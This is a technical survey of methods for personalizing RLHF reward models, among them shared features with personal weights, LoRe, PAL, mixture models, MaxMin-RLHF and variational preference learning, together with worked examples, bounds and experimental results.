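*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the number of parameters in separate models for each annotator with the number in a shared model with personal weights, when the features are themselves weighted sums of the network's numbers. With 1,000 annotators and 4,096 numbers per answer, the separate models have about 4.1 million weights in total. A shared model with ten features has 40,960 parameters for the features and 10,000 personal weights, and each new annotator adds ten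 more weights.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025) traces the idea to collaborative ranking, which assumes that a small number of dimensions explain everyone's taste and uses them to predict a user's preferences over a large catalog from a few comparisons. A catalog has a fixed list of items, so a program can store each item's features in a table. There are too many possible prompts and answers for that, so a reward model needs a network that computes the features from the text.

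Training has two stages. In the first, developers learn the features and the annotators' weights together, by minimizing

$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(\langle w_h,\; \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)\rangle\big)$$

over all comparisons. This is the ordinary reward-model loss with a personal score in place of the common one. The only extra information it needs is a code showing which choices came from the same annotator, and the code need not reveal who that is. Because the loss multiplies two unknowns, it has many local minima, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that results varied widely between training runs. Their method, PReF, reduces the variation by starting from a matrix decomposition of the observed choices and penalizing large weights. It also selects informative questions to ask each newcomer.

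In the second stage, developers freeze the features and fit weights for someone who was not among the annotators. The feature differences in the newcomer's comparisons are now known, so this is a logistic regression with $d$ coefficients. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is a global one. But if some weights reproduce all of the newcomer's choices, scaling them up always improves the fit, so the estimate stays finite only with a penalty or early stopping.

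### More annotators or more comparisons from each

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, call their version of this design the reward-feature model. They also prove a bound on how far a model's average loss in the training data can be from its average loss in the whole population. Suppose developers draw $m$ annotators at random and collect $n$ comparisons from each, with the loss capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any model fixed in advance, the gap is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

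$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[\,g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss among one person's comparisons, averaged over people. $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss from one person to another. Only $V_{\text{within}}$ is divided by $n$, so asking more questions makes the estimate more precise for the annotators already recruited but can't correct for annotators who are untypical of the population. Adding annotators shrinks the whole bound toward zero, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$.

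The table shows the bound for $\delta = 0.05$, with illustrative values of 0.04 for $V_{\text{within}}$ and 0.01 for $V_{\text{between}}$.

| Annotators | Comparisons from each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0.067 |
| 60 | Unlimited | 0.061 |
| 600 | 1 | 0.027 |

Asking the same 60 people unlimited questions barely lowers the bound compared with asking them ten each. Asking 600 people one question each, which keeps the total at 600 comparisons, cuts the bound by more than half.

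For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is always lowest with one comparison per annotator, and Barreto and colleagues offer this as a guide for collecting data. Following it literally would defeat the purpose of a personalized model, because if no two choices come from the same person, the data reveal no more about individuals than anonymous data do. The bound does not account for this because it applies to a model fixed in advance. A second bound, for models selected by training, adds a term for the model's flexibility. To extend it to new people, Barreto and colleagues treat the fitting of weights as part of the model, so each person must also supply a separate batch of comparisons for the fitting. The result therefore favors recruiting more people over asking each person more questions, but only after each person has answered enough to fit their weights.

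### Tests with simulated people

Barreto and colleagues simulated annotators so that they could vary how much people disagree. They took pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with 60,829 pairs for training and 985 for testing, and computed 13 features of each answer. These included its length, its share of adjectives, its use of alliteration and the share of its words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated annotator either likes or dislikes each feature, so there are 8,192 possible annotators. An annotator's score for an answer is the sum of the features they like minus the sum of those they dislike, and they always choose the answer with the higher score.

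By default, each person had a 70% chance of liking each feature. Sixty simulated annotators labeled the training pairs, and another 500 people served as newcomers. The reward-feature model had no access to the 13 features, so it had to learn its own from the annotators' choices. It was Gemma, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, with the final layer replaced by 32 outputs.

| Method | Comparisons from each newcomer | Held-out accuracy |
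|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | None | 62.6% |
| Pooled fit with its last layer refitted to each person | 10 | 62.9% |
| Small network learned together with newcomers' weights, three layers | 10 | 55.4% |
| The same | 100 | 57.1% |
| Reward-feature model | 5 | 58.9% |
| Reward-feature model | 10 | 70.5% |
| Reward-feature model | 30 | 76.6% |
| Reward-feature model | 90 | 79.0% |

With ten comparisons, the reward-feature model beat the pooled model by about eight percentage points. The advantage grew to 14 points with 30 comparisons, although that result varied considerably between runs. With five or fewer, the reward-feature model did worse than the pooled model, so the average preference is a better choice for a newcomer who has answered only a few questions. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes how to reduce this problem by training the starting values of the weights so that a little data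 from a new person is enough to adjust them.

Refitting the last layer of the pooled model for each person hardly helped. Barreto and colleagues infer that a network trained without distinguishing people doesn't learn the features on which they differ. This is plausible, because if half the annotators like long answers and half dislike them, length doesn't help predict choices in the pooled data. But the refitted layer had 1,024 weights per person, compared with 32 in the reward-feature model, so the poor result could also come from fitting too many weights to ten comparisons. The three-layer network in the table follows a design by Park and colleagues, and Barreto and colleagues attribute its low accuracy to too many parameters.

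They also gave two language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, ten of a person's past choices and asked them to predict the next one. Neither did better than chance. In a separate test with a simulated person who cared only about helpfulness, Gemini was right 63.4% of the time without examples and 62.0% with ten, so it apparently did not use them. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. The reward-feature model was about as accurate as variational preference learning, a latent-variable method (61.6% versus 61.5%), on new choices by four simulated annotators who were included in the training data for both methods.

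Accuracy for newcomers rose as the number of annotators increased from 20 to 100, as the bound suggests. When Barreto and colleagues made tastes more diverse, the pooled fit became less accurate, but a reward-feature model with at least 32 features lost almost no accuracy. The personalized scores also helped select answers. The researchers generated 40 new answers to each test prompt and selected the one each model scored highest. By the simulated person's own scoring, the reward-feature model's selection beat the pooled fit's more often than it lost, and its advantage grew with the number of answers to choose from.

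These results show that the model can learn which of two answers a person prefers, but bargaining also requires the ratios of utility differences. The simulated people chose without noise, so their choices depended only on the order of their scores. The model still produces these ratios because it assumes that scores are weighted sums of features, but held-out accuracy doesn't test whether the ratios are correct. The simulated people also gave every feature a weight of the same size, so they differed in which features they liked but not in how much they cared about one feature relative to another.

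Another experiment used existing reward models in place of people, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on the PersonalLLM dataset. The researchers held out each of these models in turn, trained on the others, and treated the held-out one as a new user with 50 comparisons. They kept only the pairs on which more than two models disagreed with the majority. The reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled fit in most cases. The reward models used in place of people reflect real human choices, but each is itself a pooled fit to many people, so they probably differ from one another less than individuals do.

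### LoRe and the sign of the weights

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modeling, uses the same inner product but requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Each personal reward function is therefore a weighted average of the shared features, which Bose and colleagues call a reward basis. In their experiments, they left a pretrained reward model unchanged and learned only a linear map from its 4,096-dimensional embedding to the basis.

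The restriction matters most when there is only one feature. Weights must be non-negative and sum to one, so a single weight must equal 1 for everyone, and LoRe reduces to a pooled model. Suppose the feature is length and answer A is 1 unit longer than answer B. LoRe then predicts that everyone chooses A 73% of the time, even if Ana likes long answers and Ben likes short ones. If weights could be negative, Ana could have a weight of 1 and Ben a weight of −1, and the model would predict that Ana chooses A 73% of the time and Ben 27%.

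LoRe can also represent Ana and Ben if it has a second basis function equal to minus the length. Ana then puts all her weight on the first function and Ben puts all his on the second, while someone indifferent to length weights the two equally. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with 60 simulated people who had conflicting tastes. LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices with one basis function and 89% with two. A model with signed weights predicted 89% with only one.

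More generally, $K+1$ basis functions with LoRe's weights can represent the same people as $K$ features with signed weights, as long as the basis functions surround zero and are large enough to describe the most decisive person. If they don't surround zero, requiring the weights to sum to one creates another problem. Halving all of someone's weights would describe a person with the same tastes but noisier choices, but LoRe does not allow this because the halved weights sum to ½. The fitted weights must then misrepresent either how consistent that person is or how they trade one feature against another. An error in a person's overall scale does not affect bargaining, but an error in the trade-offs can, because it changes the ratios of utility differences.

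Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PersonalLLM with 1,000 simulated annotators, who made 45 comparisons each, and 1,000 newcomers, who made nine each. Each simulated person scored answers by a weighted average of ten existing reward models' scores, with non-negative weights that summed to one. This is exactly the form that LoRe assumes. Lee and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a smaller network, which they trained in full, and included PReF, whose weights can be negative. The table gives held-out accuracy in the setting where the simulated people differed most.

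| Method | Bose and colleagues: annotators | Bose and colleagues: newcomers | Lee and colleagues: annotators | Lee and colleagues: newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | 86.3% | 86.4% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| LoRe | 94.3% | 93.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| PReF | Not tested | Not tested | 94.4% | 81.1% |

LoRe clearly beat the pooled fit in the original test but did slightly worse than it in the repetition, even though the simulated people suited LoRe's assumptions. The two teams used different networks, which may explain the discrepancy. Eldagla and colleagues also report that a formatting error in LoRe's released code had inflated its published accuracy on real annotators. PReF did best of the three for annotators in the training data and worst for new ones, probably because unrestricted weights can describe more kinds of people but also overfit more easily to a few choices.

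### Different features, the same reward function

Even a perfect fit does not determine what the individual features are. Take someone with a weight of 2 on detail and 1 on warmth, and an answer with 3 units of detail and 1 of warmth, whose score is $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 7$. Now replace the two features by their sum and their difference, which are 4 and 2 for this answer, and change the weights to 1.5 and 0.5. The score is $1.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 2 = 7$ again, and the same conversion preserves every score for every person. In general, for any invertible matrix $R$,

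$$\langle w_h, \phi\rangle = \langle R^{-\top} w_h,\; R\,\phi\rangle,$$

so multiplying the features by $R$ and adjusting everyone's weights to match leaves all predictions as they were. No amount of data about choices can favor one version over another.

Barreto and colleagues suggest reading each learned feature as a criterion people use, and each weight as how much a person values it. The choices alone don't justify that reading. Two people may have the same weight on the first feature in one version of the model and different weights on it in another version that predicts the same choices, so "these two care equally about the first feature" isn't a fact about them. Eldagla and colleagues point out that an analyst could make a feature as similar as desired to a concept such as helpfulness without changing any prediction. They therefore interpret only each person's complete reward function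 and the function that everyone shares. LoRe's restriction on the weights rules out most of these transformations, so its basis is less arbitrary than one with signed weights.

The ambiguity is mostly harmless for bargaining, because the Nash product depends on each person's scores for the outcomes, and those are the same in every version. It does matter when developers estimate a newcomer's weights with a penalty on their size, as Shenfeld and colleagues do. If a feature's values become ten times larger, a weight one tenth as large has the same effect on the scores but incurs a much smaller penalty. The estimate then relies more on that feature, and the newcomer's reward function changes even though their choices have not. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by instead penalizing the size of the combined reward direction, which is the same in every version.

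## Mixtures of reward functions for groups of people

Personal weights give every annotator a different reward function. A mixture model assumes instead that people fall into a few groups and that everyone in a group has the same reward function. Fitting the model then requires estimating only a few functions and which group each annotator belongs to.

In a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, group $k$ has a reward function $r_k$ and makes up a share $\eta_k$ of the population. The data do not show who belongs to which group, so the probability of annotator $i$'s choices is an average over the $K$ groups:

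$$P_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k L_{i,k}, \qquad L_{i,k} = \prod_{j} \sigma\big(r_k(x_j,y_{w,j}) - r_k(x_j,y_{l,j})\big).$$

The product runs over the annotator's choices, and $L_{i,k}$ is the probability that a member of group $k$ would make all of them. The sum is outside the product because a person stays in the same group for every choice.

### Expectation-maximization on a small example

Developers can use expectation-maximization when they know neither the groups nor their reward functions. It starts from a guess, then alternates between estimating which group each person belongs to, based on the current reward functions, and fitting an ordinary reward model to each group.

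Suppose four annotators each choose five times between a long answer and a short one. Ines chooses the long answer five times, Omar four times, Lena twice and Raj never. We assume the annotators come from two groups. We start by guessing that the groups are equally large and that members choose the long answer 60% of the time in group 1 and 40% in group 2.

The first step computes the probability that each annotator belongs to each group,

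$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k L_{i,k}}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell L_{i,\ell}}.$$

A member of group 1 would produce Ines's record with probability $0.6^5 \approx 0.078$ and a member of group 2 with probability $0.4^5 \approx 0.010$, so the probability that she belongs to group 1 is 88%. For Lena's record, the two probabilities are 0.023 and 0.035, so the probability that she belongs to group 1 is 40%.

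The second step refits each group's reward function to everyone's choices, weighted by these probabilities. Ines's choices count 0.88 toward group 1 and 0.12 toward group 2. The weighted share of long answers is now 76% in group 1 and 29% in group 2. Each group's new size is the average of its membership probabilities. Both steps then repeat with the new values.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
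|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines is in group 1 | 88% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Omar is in group 1 | 77% | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| Lena is in group 1 | 40% | 23% | 13% | 5% |
| Raj is in group 1 | 12% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Group 1 chooses the long answer | 76% | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Group 2 chooses the long answer | 29% | 20% | 19% | 20% |

In the final model, the long answer's reward is 2.07 higher than the other answer's in group 1 and 1.39 lower in group 2. Each round makes the observed choices at least as probable as before, but the procedure can stop at a local optimum that is not the best solution overall. If both groups start with the same reward function, their reward functions remain identical to each other.

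With a language model, the second step is a training run. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) keeps one copy of the model for each group and trains every copy on all comparisons, weighted by $\gamma_{i,k}$. A variant that uses less compute assigns each annotator entirely to the more probable group. In the example, it would put Ines and Omar in group 1 and Lena and Raj in group 2, estimate rates of 90% and 20%, and stop, because nobody would change groups in the next round. But this variant gives someone with a 60% probability of belonging to a group the same weight as someone with a 99% probability.

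### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use the variant with full assignment to learn a reward function for each group, and then train one system for all groups by the max-min rule. The system's policy $\pi$ should solve

$$\max_\pi \; \min_k \; \mathbb{E}\,[r_k(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

At each step the algorithm finds the group whose expected reward is lowest and updates the policy to raise it.

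In the main experiment, GPT-4 played 60 annotators in two groups of 30, each with its own instructions about which answers to prefer. For each of three such pairs of groups, the algorithm had sorted all 60 annotators correctly after the fourth round. This was an easy case, since there were two groups with distinct tastes and the researchers told the algorithm to look for two.

A single reward model predicted minorities' choices poorly. When the groups were equally large, it predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

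The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with each method and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the untrained version. The table shows how often the trained version won according to each group's preferences. Group B is the minority in the last column.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF (A, B) | Single reward, equal groups (A, B) | Single reward, ten to one (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
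| First | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF's win rate for the minority was 10 to 15 points higher than the single reward's. But its groups were learned from evenly split data, so it is fairer to compare it with the single reward trained on balanced data (middle column), where its advantage is mostly under three points. The test used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of around seven points. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a pooled reward underweights minority preferences than that max-min training improves on a pooled reward trained on balanced data.

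The objective also compares scores that have no common zero. Adding 5 to all of group 2's scores would leave its predicted choices unchanged, but it could make group 1 the worst-off group at every step, so that training would serve only group 1. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimize the largest regret of any group, where a group's regret is the reward it would get from its own best policy minus the reward it gets from the shared one. The subtraction cancels the added constant but doesn't remove differences in scale, so a group with more consistent choices, and therefore larger score differences, still tends to have larger regrets.

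### PAL and blends of prototypes

PAL, a method from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, lets people fall between groups. It builds on the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. People and options occupy the same space, and each person prefers the options nearest to their own ideal point. In PAL's first version, person $i$'s reward for an answer is

$$r_i(x,y) = -\big\|f(x,y) - f(a_i)\big\|^2, \qquad a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,p_k,$$

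where $f$ is a learned map into the space, $p_1,\dots,p_K$ are prototype ideal points learned from everyone, and person $i$'s weights are non-negative and sum to one. Someone with all their weight on one prototype is an ordinary member of a group.

Suppose the space has one dimension, length in hundreds of words, and the prototypes are at 1 and 5. A person with weights of ¾ and ¼ has an ideal point of 2, or 200 words. An answer of 300 words scores −1 and one of 500 words scores −9. This person likes medium-length answers best. A personal weight on length cannot represent that preference, because it makes longer answers either always better or always worse.

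When $f$ is linear, as here, blending the ideal points is equivalent to blending the prototypes' reward functions. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the average of $-(y-1)^2$ and $-(y-5)^2$ is $-(y-2)^2 - 3$, and the constant doesn't affect any choice. PAL's second version blends reward functions directly by taking the inner product of an answer's features with a weighted average of $K$ prototype vectors, which depend on the prompt. PAL is therefore close to LoRe, with the same restriction on the weights. PAL and LoRe differ more when $f$ is a nonlinear network, because $f$ then generally doesn't map a blend of points to the same blend of their images.

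Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts, labeled so that a majority of annotators preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. With two prototypes, the larger version of PAL predicted 92.8% of held-out choices by annotators in the training data and 91.6% of those by new annotators who had each supplied ten comparisons. The best earlier personalized method reached about 91% for annotators in the training data but only 55% for new ones, because it treated all new annotators alike. Length is an easy feature to learn, and two prototypes matched the two groups exactly.

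On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between generated images, PAL predicted 70.5% of choices, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier model. This is weak evidence of personal differences, since PAL beat the earlier model even with a single prototype. The researchers suspect that existing datasets contain little disagreement because annotators follow strict instructions. When they added red and blue filters to the images and made one group prefer red and the other prefer blue, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a pooled model.

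PAL can also represent only people whose ideal points lie between the prototypes. If the prototypes are at 100 and 500 words, PAL's estimate for someone whose ideal length is 800 words will be at most 500. Adding prototypes can extend the range, but PAL must then estimate more weights for each new person.

### When choices reveal the groups

A mixture is useful as a source of utilities only if the data determine it. As shown earlier, average utility cannot always be recovered from anonymous choices, and Chidambaram and colleagues give a simple case in which the groups cannot be recovered either. Half the population has the reward function $r$ and the other half has $-r$, so every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons, whatever $r$ is. The same data could come from two groups with weak opposing preferences, two groups with strong ones, or people who are indifferent between the answers.

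*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that the exact pairwise win rates among at least five options almost always determine a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, even if every choice is anonymous. Fang and colleagues call this generic identifiability. It means that the solution is unique, apart from how the groups are numbered, except for a set of parameter values with zero volume. Four options are too few because they have only six pairwise win rates but seven unknowns (three free scores for each group, plus the group size). Five options have ten win rates and nine unknowns.

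The theorem assumes unlimited data, and finite data give only weak evidence of separate groups. Suppose half of people give answer A a reward 1 higher than answer B, and the other half give it a reward 0.5 lower. Answer A then wins 55.4% of comparisons. If everyone instead preferred A by the average, 0.25, it would win 56.2%. A single reward function could match the 55.4% with a slightly smaller difference, so only small inconsistencies across many pairs could reveal the two groups. Chatbot data also rarely include five answers to one prompt with every pair compared many times.

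In *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*, Oh and Shah (2014) show that populations with different preferences can produce the same anonymous pairwise comparisons. In their example, half of the first population ranks four options a, b, c, d and the other half ranks them b, a, d, c. Half of the second population ranks them b, a, c, d and the other half a, b, d, c. Everyone chooses without noise, which is a limiting case of the Bradley–Terry model. The two populations have the same pairwise win rates and the same distribution of rankings over any three options. They differ only in whether the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d, and detecting this requires at least two choices from the same person.

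Chidambaram and colleagues prove that having each person choose once among three answers can be enough if the number of people is unlimited, rewards are weighted sums of known features, and those features vary widely across the answers. Oh and Shah's example, with four fixed options and noise-free choices, does not meet these conditions.

Linked choices provide the missing information more directly. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares how often two people disagree on a question with how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. The gap between the two rates measures lasting differences between people. In the earlier example, eight people prefer A by 1 and two prefer B by 10. Two randomly drawn people would disagree 48.6% of the time, but one person asked twice would give different answers only 31.5% of the time. If all ten preferred A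 by 0.34, both rates would be 48.6%.

With two answers per person, we can tell that groups exist but not what they are. Suppose there are two groups and one question. The unknowns are each group's probability of choosing A and the size of group 1. One answer per person gives A's win rate. A second adds how often people repeat their choice, and a third adds how often they choose A all three times, which gives three equations for the three unknowns. Oh and Shah's algorithm applies the same principle to many questions, using statistics on pairs and triples of choices by the same person. Some people may also have no preference and pick at random when forced to choose. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeated questions cannot distinguish this from ordinary inconsistency, so annotators need the option of declining to choose.

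### How much data clustering needs

*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) analyzes how to sort $n$ people into groups using their comparisons of $m$ fixed items, when the $r$ groups are equally large. Two people in the same group may have compared entirely different pairs, so matching their choices pair by pair is unreliable. The algorithm instead computes each item's wins minus its losses for each person, which reduces up to $m(m-1)/2$ noisy entries per person to $m$ more stable ones. It then groups people with similar scores and fits a Bradley–Terry model to each group.

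The algorithm estimates almost everyone's scores accurately if the number of comparisons from each group is on the order of

$$r\,\max\{m,n\}\,\log m\,\log^2 n.$$

If there are about as many items as people, each person must supply roughly $r^2$ comparisons, times logarithmic factors, where $r$ is the number of groups. Doubling the number of groups therefore quadruples the comparisons needed from each person, since there are more groups to tell apart and fewer people in each. The guarantee allows a fraction $1/\log n$ of each group to be misplaced, or about one person in seven when $n$ is 1,000. Wu and colleagues prove that a few misplaced people have little effect on the group's estimated scores.

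For two groups of 500 people and 100 items, the expression gives about 440,000 comparisons per group, or 880 per person. The theorem's condition for accurate clustering also includes a factor of 512, which would require more comparisons than there are pairs to compare. The theorem therefore describes how the required number of comparisons grows, and the algorithm may need far fewer in practice. The analysis assumes that the number of groups is known, the groups' scores are random and unrelated, and everyone judges the same items, which chatbot users rarely do.

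### Sets of reward functions without owners

Some methods learn several reward functions from anonymous comparisons without identifying which people each function represents. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, Pareto-optimal preference learning, which starts with many random candidate functions. To select a candidate, the algorithm puts the comparisons in random order and discards the candidates that get the first one wrong, then those that get the second one wrong, and so on, skipping any comparison that would eliminate all the remaining candidates. The survivor goes into the next generation. After many such selections, each with a new order, the algorithm adds random noise to the survivors and repeats the process with them. Comparisons early in the order take priority, so different orders favor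 candidates that suit different people.

The aim is to find a set of Pareto-optimal functions. A function is Pareto-optimal if no other function gets all the same comparisons right and some additional ones too. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that if people choose without noise, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal. However, a Pareto-optimal function may not be the best one for any group. In Oh and Shah's example, all four rankings are Pareto-optimal for the choices of either population, although each population contains only two of them.

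On the earlier test with harmful prompts, the method scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 17.6% of prompts, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Ranking answers by the bottom tenth of their scores across the set lowered this to 15.0%, slightly above the 13.4% for the best version of distributional preference learning.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains a set of reward models that together reproduce the annotators' vote shares, but none of them represents a particular annotator. Each model has its own weight, and each new one trains on the errors left by the previous ones. A small set can be enough, just as a small poll can describe a large country, because the reward functions of $k$ randomly drawn annotators would match the true shares with an expected squared error of at most $1/(4k)$, however many annotators there are. In tests on four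 datasets, two to four models were enough to beat any single model that always picks the same winner for a given pair, and the gains tapered off after about six.

The paper acknowledges that infinitely many populations fit the same shares, so a calibrated set may not contain the real people's preferences. For example, Oh and Shah's two populations would each be perfectly calibrated to the other's data. A developer can use a few of someone's choices to pick the function that suits them best, as Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues do, but the right function may not be in the set.

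Both methods check only which answer a function scores higher, not by how much, which is a further problem for bargaining. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues define a group as people who rank everything identically. Two people would therefore share a group if one valued the gentle, balanced and blunt comments on a poem at 10, 9 and 0 and the other valued them at 10, 1 and 0.

### Groups as parties to a bargain

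A mixture of Bradley–Terry models estimates the sizes of utility differences for groups, but not for their individual members. In the example with four annotators, Lena chose the long answer twice in five times, which on its own suggests that she prefers the short one by about 0.4. Her group's function gives a difference of 1.39, the same as for Raj, who never chose the long answer. Pooling their choices is partly useful, because five choices are a small sample and the group's data steady the estimate. But if Lena's tastes really do differ from the group's, more data from her won't correct the function as long as she stays in the group.

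Using one reward function for a group can also hide a member's objection to an outcome. Suppose an outcome is better than the disagreement point by 4 for one member and worse by 1 for another. A group function near their average gives a gain of about 1.5, so the outcome counts as acceptable to the whole group in the Nash product, even though the second member would prefer no agreement.

The number of groups can also change the bargain. Suppose an assistant gives long answers with probability $x$ and short ones otherwise. Group 1 gains $x$, group 2 gains $1-x$, and both get 0 if they disagree. The bargain maximizes the product of the gains, $x(1-x)$, which is largest at $x = ½$. If the developer splits group 1 into two groups with the same tastes, the product becomes $x^2(1-x)$ and the solution moves to $x = ⅔$, although nobody's preferences have changed. Raising each group's gain to the power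 of its number of members removes this effect, because each person then contributes one factor to the product, but the result then depends on accurate group sizes.

Even with that correction, the number of groups determines whose utilities are merged. Chidambaram and colleagues treat it as a setting to be tuned, usually by choosing the number that best predicts held-out choices. A minority of 1% hardly affects average accuracy, so this test gives little reason to model it separately. Larger datasets can support more groups, so a minority might get its own place in the bargain only once the developer has collected enough data.

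## Inferring a latent variable for each person

A mixture model has a fixed number of groups, and it gives someone who belongs to none of them the utilities of the closest group. Latent-variable methods instead use a neural network to infer each person's position in a continuous space from that person's choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known of these methods.

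### Variational preference learning

The position is a latent variable $z$, a list of 512 or 1,024 numbers in the language-model experiments. Nobody observes $z$, and its individual numbers have no fixed meaning. The method uses two networks.

The encoder takes a few of person $h$'s comparisons, $D_h$, as input. A language model first turns each answer, together with its prompt, into a vector. The encoder then combines the vectors for the chosen and rejected answers in each comparison into one, merges the resulting vectors across comparisons, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every number in $z$. These define a normal distribution $q(z \mid D_h)$ over the person's possible positions.

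The decoder takes an answer and a value of $z$ and outputs a score $r(x,y,z)$. For a given $z$, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with these scores. Personal weights on shared features are the special case in which $z$ is the list of weights and the decoder takes its inner product with the features. A general decoder can also represent someone who likes medium-length answers best.

A newcomer answers two to eight questions, and the encoder produces that person's distribution in one pass, without further training. But the estimate depends on what the encoder learned from other people, so if the training data contain nobody similar, it may be wrong however many questions the newcomer answers.

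### The training objective

In a mixture model, the probability of a person's choices is a sum over groups. With a continuous $z$ it becomes an integral over all positions, which is too expensive to compute. Variational inference, a standard approximation, maximizes a lower bound on its logarithm instead. Up to the scaling of the first term, Poddar and colleagues maximize the average over people of

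$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_h)}\Big[\sum_j \log \sigma\big(r(x_j,y_{w,j},z) - r(x_j,y_{l,j},z)\big)\Big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term measures how well the decoder predicts the person's choices when $z$ is drawn from their distribution. The second term penalizes that distribution for differing from the prior $p(z)$, which is the same for everyone and usually standard normal. The weight $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

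For one number in $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the KL term is $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2)$. It is 0 if the encoder outputs the prior, 0.82 for a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and 2.31 for the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1. More precise estimates of a person therefore incur a larger penalty. Raising the predicted probability of a person's choice from 50% improves the first term by at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so with $\beta = 1$ a single comparison cannot offset a KL term of 0.82, but two might.

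With $\beta = 1$, the objective is a true lower bound. It is tightest when $q$ equals the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over $z$ implied by the prior and the person's choices. The standard deviations would then be proper error bars on the person's position.

### Choosing the questions

Some questions reveal more about a person than others. Poddar and colleagues built a dataset, Pets, with two types of simulated people. Both like birds most and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other cats to dogs. Asking someone to choose between a dog and a cat therefore reveals their type, while asking them to choose between a bird and a rabbit reveals nothing about it.

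The method looks for the set of questions whose answers should reduce uncertainty about $z$ the most, as measured by mutual information. It samples many candidate sets, runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each set, and keeps the best one. In simulated robot tasks, the method needed about half as many answers as random questioning to reach the same performance.

The selection happens once, after training, so every newcomer gets the same questions, whatever they answer. The calculation also treats all patterns of answers as equally likely, which can overstate the value of a question that nearly everyone answers the same way. Poddar and colleagues did not test this selection method on language models.

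### Results with simulated people

For a harder test than Pets, the researchers used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored each answer on several qualities. One type of simulated person always chooses the more helpful answer, and another always chooses the more honest one. A four-type version adds one type that chooses by instruction-following and one that chooses by truthfulness. The researchers removed pairs on which all types agreed. The table shows held-out accuracy for models based on GPT-2.

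| Data | Pooled fit | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 100% |
| Pets, dogs against cats only | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two types | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four types | 53.5% | 61.5% |

With two types, the pooled fit could hardly do better than chance, because the types disagreed on every remaining pair. An ordinary reward model trained on the honest type alone reached 77.0%. In the four-type data, if the other types are about as predictable, variational preference learning closed only about a third of the gap between the pooled fit and a separate model for each type. The method still beat the pooled fit when the researchers reversed a quarter of the answers its encoder read.

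### From a latent variable to a utility function

In principle, the method provides what bargaining needs. Each value of $z$ gives a complete utility function, and draws from a person's distribution over $z$ give several functions that fit their choices. Unlike distributional preference learning, the method scores all the answers together in each draw, so the draws also show how uncertain the ratios of utility differences are.

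Suppose one draw scores the gentle, balanced and blunt comments on a poem at 2, 1.8 and 0, and another scores them at 2, 0.2 and 0. The person's order of preference is then clear, but how much they would value the balanced comment as a compromise is almost unknown.

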